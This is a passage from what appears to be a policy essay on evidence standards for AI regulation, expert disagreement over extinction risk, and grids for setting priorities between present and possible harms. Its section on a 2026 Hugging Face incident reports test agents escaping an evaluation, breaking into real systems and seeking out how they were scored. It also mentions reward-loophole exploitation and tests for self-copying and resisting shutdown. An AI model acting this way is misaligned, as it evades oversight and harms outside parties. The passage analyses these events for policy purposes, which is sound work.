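The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of coding tasks agents could reliably complete grew from under 10 minutes to about 30 minutes in a year. Treating that as a threefold increase gives a factor of about 1.7 for six months. These figures describe software, and nobody has shown that practical help in a biology laboratory improves at the same speed. The calculation therefore means that Hong and colleagues tested models well behind the ones a government reading their paper has to regulate, but not that the true benefit to novices is now 2.8 times what they measured.

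Some findings stay relevant longer than others. For example, beginners will probably still need practice to handle cells without contaminating them, whichever chatbot they use. The trial's design also remains useful, and governments would learn more from repeating it with newer models and more participants than from arguing over nine successes from 2025.

Developers faced the dilemma in 2025, when several added safeguards to new models without proof of danger, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, which was later among the models in the biology trial. The trial does not show that adding the safeguards was a mistake, since its main result could not exclude a doubling of success rates. A company can also relax a safeguard that proves unnecessary, which makes that mistake easier to correct than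 an irreversible release of a pathogen.

### California's broader standard

Bommasani and colleagues respond to the dilemma by widening what counts as evidence. They note that evidence-based policy in medicine often gives priority to randomised trials, but they consider the science of AI evaluation too immature for that. They therefore want policymakers to combine observed harm with historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. As an example, they point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would cause enormous harm without watching one explode.

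They still distinguish stronger evidence from weaker. Following the first International AI Safety Report, they count scams, bias and privacy violations among the risks with established evidence of harm. They describe the evidence for large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as unclear but growing. They also want policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what existing technology already makes possible. The biology trial illustrates this approach because it compared AI with ordinary internet access rather than with no help at all.

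The standard is harder to apply than the nuclear example suggests. Physicists can predict an explosion because they have well-tested equations. No one has a comparable theory for calculating from a model's training how it will behave with access to thousands of computers. A simulation of a future AI system depends on assumptions about that system, and those assumptions may be exactly what people disagree about.

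The lessons drawn from historical comparisons depend on which cases one chooses. The California Report, by Bommasani and colleagues, discusses tobacco and oil companies that misrepresented or suppressed evidence of harm. They say they do not mean to attribute the same motives to AI companies, and they also include cases such as seat belts and building codes, where rules supported both innovation and public trust. These examples can show which incentives to watch for, but they provide little evidence of how likely an AI catastrophe is.

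The broader standard is therefore more useful for deciding what evidence to admit than how much weight to give it. It offers no method for weighing a worrying simulation against an inconclusive trial. One reasonable test is whether the exercise could have had a different result. A red team learns something when it tries and fails to break a safeguard, because it could have succeeded, whereas the outcome of a scenario written to illustrate a disaster is decided in advance.

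### How much evidence a rule should need

When he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Newsom said that California's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that evidence is indispensable but argues that setting the standard of evidence too high makes evidence harder to obtain.

Their first reason is that the available evidence is already skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also learn more about what is easy to measure. It is fairly simple to train a model not to insult a group of people, but much harder to find the subtle associations that remain. A good record can also mislead people about a disaster that has no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger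 had launched successfully nine times before the launch that killed its crew, and engineers discounted the warnings partly because of that record.

Technology companies fund or employ many of the people who study AI, which is another source of bias. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence in public comments to US regulators, discusses a related danger called information capture. Regulated companies may gain control over a decision by supplying so much complex technical information that officials come to rely on the companies to explain it.

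Casper and colleagues also compare today's demands for evidence with earlier campaigns. They set a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047 beside a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper against action on climate change. All three warn, in very similar terms, against acting on the evidence available at the time. The resemblance is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it doesn't prove that the letter was wrong, because people also ask for more evidence when the evidence is poor.

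Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish two types of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but they argue that it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information. They list 15 process measures, including registration of frontier models, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

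The obvious objection to process rules is the burden on developers. Casper and colleagues answer that paperwork is usually less of a burden than a ban, and that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work. Both points are fair, though the two types of rule can have similar effects. If a developer needs an outside assessment before release and there are very few qualified assessors, a process rule could delay a model for months. Governments will also learn little from the documents unless they employ people who can understand them.

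One of the paper's main targets was *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 others, which argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues considered the article's proposed milestones too vague to use, and pointed out that five of its 17 authors had undisclosed commercial affiliations. A note later added to the article said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming those affiliations.

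The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and many of the same co-authors argued that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it. The California Report likewise recommends public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reporting of adverse events, all of which are close to items on Casper and colleagues' list. Neither side says clearly how much evidence would justify moving from disclosure to limits on what developers may build or release.

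A stricter demand for evidence followed in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI agents acting together might seize control of large parts of the internet within a year. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues that an outcome's severity is little evidence of its probability, and that once extinction is considered possible, almost any sacrifice begins to look acceptable. The article's model is a check made in 1942 by Manhattan Project scientists, who calculated whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere and found that it could not.

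The warning about severity and probability is right, but the 1942 example supports asking developers, rather than the people who raise concerns, to provide the evidence. The people building the bomb worked to show that a test would be safe, without waiting for worried colleagues to prove that the atmosphere would burn. By the same standard, AI developers would have to investigate a serious danger before they proceed, even though they lack equations that could settle the question as clearly.

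The evidence a government needs should also depend on what it proposes to do. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance each year of an AI-related accident that costs $100 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If a reporting rule costs $10 million a year and prevents even a fifth of that loss, it is worth having. A ban that costs $10 billion a year and prevents the accident entirely would be worth having only if the yearly chance of the accident were at least one in ten. Weak evidence of a danger may therefore be enough to justify a cheap rule but far from enough to justify an expensive one. This arithmetic helps much less with extinction, where people disagree about both the probability and how to value the loss.

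### The Hugging Face incident

People can accept the same facts about the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 and draw different conclusions. OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills when they got past the limits of the test and entered Hugging Face's real systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. They appeared to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

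Two writers in The Breakthrough Journal argue that this was an engineering failure. They say OpenAI had given the agents impossible tasks and enormous computing budgets, placed them in a poorly secured environment and deliberately switched off safeguards that it uses in its commercial products. They add that earlier training had rewarded undetected cheating. On this account, the agents need not have had a will of their own. The writers say they have no special expertise in AI, and they agree that it brings real risks. A Bloomberg editorial, published in The Korea Times as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, similarly attributes the recent "rogue" incidents largely to flaws in oversight and engineering that known security practices can mitigate.

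The other reading is that the incident was an early sign of loss of control. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues described models that exploited loopholes in their objectives. They called the effects benign at that point but thought these effects might foreshadow harm. Thirteen months later, agents looking for a way to score well broke into another company. The World Internet Conference cited the case under catastrophic and existential risks, which fits this reading.

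Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The break-in does not meet this definition because OpenAI was able to intervene. They also judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for such a scenario, but they relied on evidence published before December 2025. The break-in is a good reason to revisit that judgement, though one contained incident cannot overturn it.

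The two readings are more compatible than their supporters tend to suggest. If training rewarded undetected cheating and the agents then cheated in a new setting, that is both an engineering failure and the mechanism that many people who worry about loss of control have in mind. A more secure test environment would make escape harder for agents but would not remove their tendency to try, which might reappear wherever security was weaker.

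Anthropic's incidents that summer are easier to explain as engineering failures than OpenAI's. According to the World Internet Conference, misconfigured test environments allowed Anthropic's models to reach external systems, whereas OpenAI's model circumvented controls. Better configuration would fix most of Anthropic's problem but only part of OpenAI's.

The Breakthrough Journal's best point is that every high-profile incident has involved models in training or under test, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial products with reasonable safeguards. This limits what the break-in at Hugging Face can show about an ordinary chatbot. It is less reassuring for outsiders, because Hugging Face was attacked even though the model had not been released. If governments disregard evidence because it comes from a test, they will have to wait for the harm that the test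 was meant to help them avoid.

Researchers could help separate the explanations by repeating the evaluation in a properly sealed copy of the environment, with tasks that the agents can solve and the usual safeguards switched on. If attempts to break out almost disappeared, the engineering explanation would look much stronger. If they continued, and became more common in more capable models, the case for an early sign of loss of control would be stronger. Researchers would also need to know how many similar evaluations had passed without trouble, because one break-in is enough to establish that such an event can happen, but not to estimate how often.

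## What to do when experts disagree about extinction

Nobody can calculate the chance of extinction from past cases, because there are none. Public estimates are personal judgements, and they vary widely. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment, agreed with him and put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

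These people were answering different questions, and details get lost when others repeat the figures. Hubinger's estimate covers the decade to 2036. The summary of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", and *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) changed it to 2030, although both articles also quoted his actual words. If the risk is spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, while over four years it is about 2.6%.

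### How far apart the experts are

Surveys include many researchers who never make headlines. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest survey by AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports a lower quartile of 1% and an upper quartile of 25%, so estimates differ by a factor of 25 even across the middle half of respondents.

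The survey appeared in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used. The wording of the questions also has a large effect. Respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and even odds that every occupation could be automated by 2098. That 56-year gap is a reason not to treat a difference of a few points in the extinction figures as meaningful.

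Who is asked matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before hearing the speakers. The question was adapted from one that AI researchers answered in 2023, with a mean of 16.2%. People who attend a talk on existential risk are likely to be worried already.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and asked about many kinds of catastrophe. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the categories they knew about, dividing 100 points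 among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030.

MIT's study page, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the experts judged 18 of 24 risk categories to have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome on current trajectories. They rated dangerous AI capabilities highest, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%.

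An outcome counts as catastrophic in this study if it kills more than a million people, causes more than $100 billion in damage, or does civilisation-scale harm to something intangible such as privacy or democratic norms. Any one of these is enough, so the result does not mean that experts see a 10% chance of mass deaths from each of 18 risks. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. If an expert added up losses over the five years, a type of fraud costing just over $20 billion a year would count as catastrophic even if nobody died.

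The threshold, which TechTarget called "deliberately high", is high compared with the harm from a biased recruitment tool but low compared with those used in forecasting tournaments. Saeri and colleagues mention one tournament that defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, and report that tournament estimates for 2030 range from 0.01% to 0.35%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also sets its threshold at the death of more than 10% of the world's population. The difference in definitions probably explains much of the gap between these figures and MIT's, though the participants differed too. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists in AI risk, some of whom nominated themselves, and acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts.

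Combining the 18 results would also be a mistake. If each category had an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. But the experts did not estimate that combined probability, and catastrophes are likely to share causes. MIT points out that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. However, engineers usually apply such limits to equipment with known failure rates, and these percentages are averages of the experts' beliefs. They are better for comparing risks than for deciding whether one exceeds a legal limit.

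### Why new evidence may not close the gap

A project by the Forecasting Research Institute gives some reason to doubt that better evidence will end expert disagreement, which frameworks often assume. The project, reported in 2024 by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, was an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together 11 people who were sceptical about existential risk from AI and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, and the other two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were all experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the wider effective altruism community.

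Over eight weeks in the spring of 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics contributed little to that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so their disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding.

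The participants then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that the answer would reduce a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 1.2 points on average, or roughly 5%.

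Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how informative the better questions were with a sceptic who starts at 1%. A worrying answer raises the estimate to about 3.4%, and a reassuring one lowers it to 0.4%. The sceptic responds to evidence, more than tripling the estimate after a worrying answer, but still ends up far below someone who started at 25%.

Despite their different headline figures, the two groups agreed on a good deal. Both thought it very likely that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. They disagreed mainly about speed. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually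 changes slowly, whereas the concerned group drew a comparison with the large mammals that died out after humans arrived. Test results in 2030 will not establish which is the better guide to AI.

The 5% figure has weaknesses. It comes from 22 people whom the researchers selected because they disagreed, and it records how far they expected to change their minds, which people may predict badly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* later found, in a spring 2026 survey, that both groups expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier. That shift could still leave them just as far apart.

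Rules that produce evidence, such as those Casper and colleagues recommend, are still worth having. A government can use the evidence to answer narrower questions, such as whether a particular model can copy itself, and can decide beforehand how it will respond to either answer. A framework that puts off all decisions until experts agree about extinction may never make any.

### Averaging 0.1% and 20%

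Suppose a minister consults two experts. One puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% and the other at 20%, which are close to the two medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's project. The arithmetic mean of these estimates is about 10%, and the geometric mean (the square root of 0.1 × 20) is about 1.4%. Now suppose a measure would cut the risk by a tenth, whatever the risk is.

| Estimate the minister uses | Risk of extinction | Reduction in percentage points | Expected deaths avoided among 8 billion people |
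|---|---|---|---|
| The sceptic's | 0.1% | 0.01 | 800,000 |
| Geometric mean | 1.4% | 0.14 | 11 million |
| Arithmetic mean | 10% | 1 | 80 million |
| The concerned expert's | 20% | 2 | 160 million |

The benefit is 200 times larger if the concerned expert is right than if the sceptic is. Changing only the type of average makes a sevenfold difference.

Either average can be reasonable. The arithmetic mean makes sense if the minister thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, but the highest estimate dominates it. If the sceptic's figure dropped from 0.1% to 0.001%, the arithmetic mean would still be 10%. The geometric mean would fall to 0.14% because it responds to ratios, and a single expert who answered zero would reduce it to zero. High estimates can also pull up the arithmetic mean in real surveys. The 2023 researchers' mean was 16.2%, while their median was 5%.

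If a measure is cheap, the choice may not matter, because even on the sceptic's figures preventing 800,000 expected deaths is a large benefit. But the table assumes both experts accept that the measure would reduce the risk by a tenth. A sceptic who thinks dangerous systems are centuries away may doubt that anything a government does now would affect them. This disagreement about what works could matter more than the disagreement about probability, but surveys rarely cover it.

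### Setting the estimates aside

One response is to ignore the percentages. Shendruk argues that they sound scientific but have no data behind them. The two writers in the Breakthrough Journal who blamed the Hugging Face incident on poor engineering add that extinction is the wrong standard. They discuss a 2025 study in which the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, looked for ways AI could cause human extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, although a war might kill hundreds of millions or even billions. The writers therefore want policymakers to examine plausible routes to catastrophe, whether or not anyone would survive.

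This works well where people understand the route. A government can ask how a terrorist would obtain a pathogen and decide to screen orders for synthetic DNA without estimating the likelihood of extinction. The approach is also easier to check because specialists can test whether each step is feasible.

It is weaker against unfamiliar dangers. The Breakthrough Journal's writers expect new risks to look much like old ones, which the concerned experts dispute. They also mock RAND for accepting that AI might secretly take over enough industry to heat the planet while assuming that it could not build more warheads. The criticism is fair, but it shows that the analysis of routes depends on guesses too. A government also cannot avoid the question of probability by declining to name a number, because if it spends nothing on preventing loss of control, it is acting as if the risk were negligible.

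### Acting on the average

A government could instead average the experts' estimates and use the result in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. This would at least make its assumptions visible. But the average depends on the type of mean and on who took part, and the estimates often include a guess about what governments will do.

Some risk estimates depend on assumptions about how governments will respond. Williams's 70% applies only if there is no regulation or slowdown, and three of the concerned forecasters became more optimistic because policymakers had started to take notice. A commenter on Hanania's article suggested that some optimists may also expect governments to restrict the technology. If a government cited these optimists' low estimates as a reason not to act, it would remove the basis for those estimates.

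A survey can deal with this by asking experts to estimate a risk with and without a policy, as Saeri and colleagues did. Their experts judged that "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts by companies and governments would reduce the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to about 12%. For competitive pressure between developers, the estimate fell from about 17% to 7%. These are large reductions, but the researchers deliberately kept the description of those efforts short. Each expert may have imagined a different set of policies, so a finance minister could not use the results to decide which policy to fund.

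Averages are more useful for tracking opinion over time. The rise in AI Impacts' median from 5% to 10% suggests that researchers became more worried during 2024, even if neither number is a reliable measure of the risk.

### Precaution against irreversible harm

Advocates of precaution argue that a government should act even though the experts disagree, because a developer can release a delayed model later but nobody can correct a mistake that ends in extinction.

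Some sceptics accept much of this. One participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's project wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die and a 25% chance. Researchers may also agree on caution without agreeing on a probability. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. However, that majority could include both researchers who want an extra month of testing and researchers who want a permanent ban.

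The argument for precaution sets no minimum probability, so the same reasoning would apply to a risk of one in a billion. Precautions can also do permanent harm. Naam (2026) warns in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* that proposed restrictions could increase the risk of totalitarianism or concentrated power. Delay harms people too if it holds up a medical treatment.

Suppose that enforcing a worldwide halt would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth but carry a 0.5% chance of producing a permanent dictatorship, and that the minister considers the two outcomes equally bad. By the concerned expert's estimate, the halt is worth doing because it removes 2 percentage points of extinction risk and adds 0.5 points of dictatorship risk. By the sceptic's estimate, it removes only 0.01 points of extinction risk for the same 0.5 points, so it does far more harm than good. If the minister combines the two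 estimates, the halt is worth doing under the arithmetic mean but not under the geometric mean. A drastic precaution therefore brings back the disagreement it was meant to avoid. Precaution is much easier to defend for short delays that a government can reverse, such as holding back one model while testers investigate a worrying result.

### Measures that make sense on every view

The remaining response is to look for measures that both experts would support, even if for different reasons. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) compares two very different forecasts. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes far more capable than people while the United States and China race each other. The other forecast is that AI will spread gradually, as earlier technologies did. The areas of agreement include keeping AI from controlling critical systems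 on its own, transparency from developers, independent audits, and preventing AI systems from improving themselves without monitoring. A sceptic might want audits to catch ordinary negligence, while a concerned expert might want them to find early signs of loss of control.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the most detailed case for centring such a policy on resilience. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they start from the view that AI resembles electricity or the internet. They expect that any transformation of society will take decades and that people and organisations will remain in control. They admit that they cannot be certain, so they propose reducing uncertainty and strengthening society's ability to withstand harm. They argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal, because the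 main dangers would then be familiar ones such as inequality.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (AI as Normal Technology, June 2026) that slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from criminals. A company has to reorganise its work before it benefits from AI, but an attacker can use a new capability at once. The damage depends on whether the capability helps attackers more than defenders and on how well society has prepared. They conclude that governments should strengthen defences.

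They went further in October 2026 in an essay in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, arguing that AI amplifies weaknesses society already has. Their main example is pandemics. In 2019 a report convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries, or roughly $8 billion to $16 billion a year if applied to the whole world. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, but governments never carried out most of the recommendations. Even after COVID-19, governments funded only a fraction of what was necessary.

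Narayanan and Kapoor think cybersecurity is in a worse state because the profession has no tradition of modelling catastrophes. Markets keep losses from everyday attacks manageable but price rare disasters badly. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, does not insure against severe state-backed cyberattacks. They consider Amodei's warning about agents taking over the internet somewhat exaggerated but worth studying. They also include slow damage among the risks, such as chatbots speeding up the decline of journalism by drawing readers away from news sites.

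Both of the minister's experts could support resilience measures, because these don't require anyone to predict where a disaster will come from. A hospital that can work on paper for a week is better prepared for a network failure, whether the cause is a criminal, a faulty update or a swarm of AI agents. Vaccine factories are useful against both natural viruses and those designed with a chatbot.

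Some measures that people call resilience fail this test. Naam wants wide access to powerful models, including open ones, so that defenders everywhere can use them. He said he would change his mind if a model could pose a material extinction risk by itself. The concerned expert thinks such a model is fairly likely, and so sees wide access as dangerous.

### Whether society could still respond

The most serious objection to relying on resilience is that it requires a society able to respond. Backup systems and emergency services help people recover from an attack, but they would be of little use if AI systems had taken control of the institutions that run them. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants also disagreed about how well society would respond to dangerous AI, which was a main reason for the gap between their estimates.

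The obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow AI down might not last, even without a takeover. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish argues that profit and the race between the United States and China may weaken them. In *AI 2027*, both countries create special economic zones that are free of some of these obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor have evidence that caution can last. In the version of their paper published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that systems for predicting crime or child maltreatment mostly still use simple, decades-old statistical methods, largely for safety reasons. But in those cases a court or public agency decides whether to adopt a tool, whereas a developer that runs thousands of agents in its own data centre does not have to wait for a cautious customer.

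The journalist Derek Thompson raised a related objection. He argued that AI's dangers emerge in ways even its developers can't predict, and that this justifies extraordinary government action, including bans on releasing some products. In their June essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such action looks attractive partly because restrictions on a few AI companies are easier to justify than changes across society, and because the US federal government has become so slow at ordinary policymaking. They want governments to get better at ordinary policymaking. They warn that governments that fail to invest in resilience will have to fall back on more burdensome and less effective measures, such as trying to stop powerful AI from spreading.

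This is a good answer to the claim that governments are too slow. A state that can't organise vaccine supplies would probably struggle to police advanced AI around the world. But their own account of pandemic policy is discouraging, because repeated warnings and a cheap remedy did not produce the investment they now recommend for a wider set of risks.

Their reply is less convincing for the extreme case. They argue that people will keep control, not that resilience would save a society that had already lost it. The 2025 paper describes what they consider the median outcome and assigns no probabilities. The expert who puts the chance of extinction at 20% could agree with them about the median, because that estimate still gives humanity an 80% chance of survival. This expert is worried about the other 20%, and resilience may do little about it.

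A minister could add a conditional rule for that case, for example that strict limits will apply if independent testers find that a model can copy itself and resist being shut down. The sceptic expects this to happen rarely or never, so has little to lose by agreeing in advance. The concerned expert gets protection that would be much harder to negotiate during an emergency. The two would still have to agree on a test that is hard to fail by accident and hard for a developer to manipulate.

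## How priorities are set between present and possible harms

A rule that takes effect only if a model fails a test needs few resources until then. Most other measures need money and staff straight away, so governments have to decide which risks to address first. The World Internet Conference proposes doing this with a grid that has two dimensions, urgency and potential consequences. Users place particular situations on the grid rather than whole risk areas, of which the conference lists five, so two situations in the same area can call for different responses.

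### How the grid works

The user first judges how urgent the situation is. It is more urgent if the harm already happens often, if similar harms can spread quickly, and if little time remains to intervene effectively. The user then judges the potential consequences, based on how far the harm could reach, how long it could last and how hard it would be to reverse. Together, the two judgements give the situation one of four priorities.

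| | Local consequences that people can correct | Widespread or lasting consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **High urgency** | Rapid response | Safeguards before deployment |
| **Lower urgency** | Routine management | Long-term monitoring |

Rapid response means containing harm that is already spreading. Platforms and institutions report incidents to one another so they can recognise similar ones, warn others at risk and direct victims to remedies. Long-term monitoring means tracking how AI affects different occupations and groups as its use expands, then making adjustments, such as to job training or teaching.

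When harm could be both severe and irreversible, developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment and have red teams attack the system. Depending on the results, they may strengthen safeguards, restrict use or postpone the release. They also keep a way for people to take over the system or return it to an earlier state. They manage other cases routinely, through quality checks, human review and user feedback.

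The World Internet Conference expects cases to change position on the grid and wants users to review them regularly. An attack that researchers have seen only in a test can become a common crime once the capability spreads, and a better safeguard can return a risk to routine management.

### Five cases on the grid

The placements below are inferences from the wording of the criteria.

| Case | Urgency | Potential consequences | Priority |
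|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-cloning fraud | High: it happens now, and criminals can repeat it cheaply | Local for each fraud | Rapid response |
| Weaker learning after an AI tutor is withdrawn | Lower: schools have time to adjust | Wide and possibly lasting | Long-term monitoring |
| A model near a biological-weapons capability | High if release is close | Widespread and hard to reverse | Safeguards before deployment |
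| An agent working in a power utility | Depends on what it can control | Anything from local to widespread | Safeguards before deployment if it controls equipment |
| A shop chatbot's mistakes | Low | Local and easy to correct | Routine management |

Speed matters most for voice-cloning fraud, because banks can already block suspicious payments and more people would be defrauded during another year of study.

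The biological case is urgent because the time to act before the developer releases the model is shrinking, even though there is no stream of incidents to respond to. The World Internet Conference cites an April 2026 international expert statement warning that models are getting better at tasks such as pathogen design, which reduces the expertise needed for biological misuse.

The agent in the power utility is harder to classify. If it only reads sensor data and drafts maintenance schedules, an engineer can check the drafts, and routine management is enough. If it can open and close circuit breakers, a wrong command could cut off part of a city before anyone could intervene. The utility would then need to test the agent before using it and keep a way to run the equipment by hand. Restoring an earlier version of the software would help less than it does after an agent deletes a database, because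 it can't undo harm to hospital patients during a power cut.

A shop can correct a chatbot's wrong price with a refund and a change to the software. It should reassess the problem if it starts using the chatbot to answer questions about medicine doses, or learns that thousands of other shops rely on the same faulty model. The World Internet Conference describes a similar danger in finance, citing the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. A few suppliers dominate the specialised chips, cloud services and pretrained models behind generative AI, so one failure could disrupt many institutions.

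### The evidence from the AI tutor study

The World Internet Conference's figure of about 17% for the tutor case comes from a randomised trial by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail. In the autumn of 2023, students in about fifty classes at a large high school in Turkey took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised on set problems and then took a closed-book exam with very similar problems.

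The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. Some students had only their notes and textbook. Others also had a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT and would give them answers. A third group had a tutor based on the same model. Teachers had supplied it with correct solutions and common mistakes, and it was instructed to give hints instead of answers.

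During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than students with no AI, and those with the hint-giving tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, which everyone took without AI, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, a drop of about 5 marks from an average of about 32 out of 100. The published standard error is compatible with a loss of about 3% to 30%.

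Students who had used the hint-giving tutor did about as well in the exam as those without AI. The result is compatible with anything from a 9% loss to a 7% gain, so *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such studies, treats it as suggesting but not establishing that better design can reduce the harm.

Bastani and colleagues think students used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers sent it repeatedly, the chatbot answered correctly only 51% of the time. They concluded that reliance on the chatbot did more damage than its wrong answers. The students did not notice that they had learned less, so they had no reason to complain. Routine management relies partly on user feedback, which is a good reason not to leave the problem to it.

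The trial is weaker evidence that the loss lasts or builds up. The exam followed the practice in the same session, and the four sessions covered about 15% of a semester's mathematics, so the trial did not measure the effect of withdrawing a tutor after years of dependence. The World Internet Conference's account of the study mentions only the chatbot that gave answers and omits a different design that largely avoided the harm.

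Two later trials, both with university students, found that AI improved learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. The gains faded for students who had the AI write for them. But students chose how to use AI, so those who delegated the writing may have differed in other ways.

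The larger trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), covered 7,200 students over three semesters. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and scores on exams taken without AI rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to roughly the 60th percentile. Two of the researchers had also worked on the Turkish trial. The courses were mostly in applied science and mathematics, and the trial was too small to show which designs worked best.

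These results make it unlikely that AI tutors harm learning in general, though they do not show that 15-year-olds would benefit in the same way. They also suggest that schools should monitor whether a tool does the work for students, not just how often students use it. A permanent ban based on the 17% figure would have been premature. Long-term monitoring suits this case because schools can change their tools as the evidence changes.

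### More caution about superintelligence

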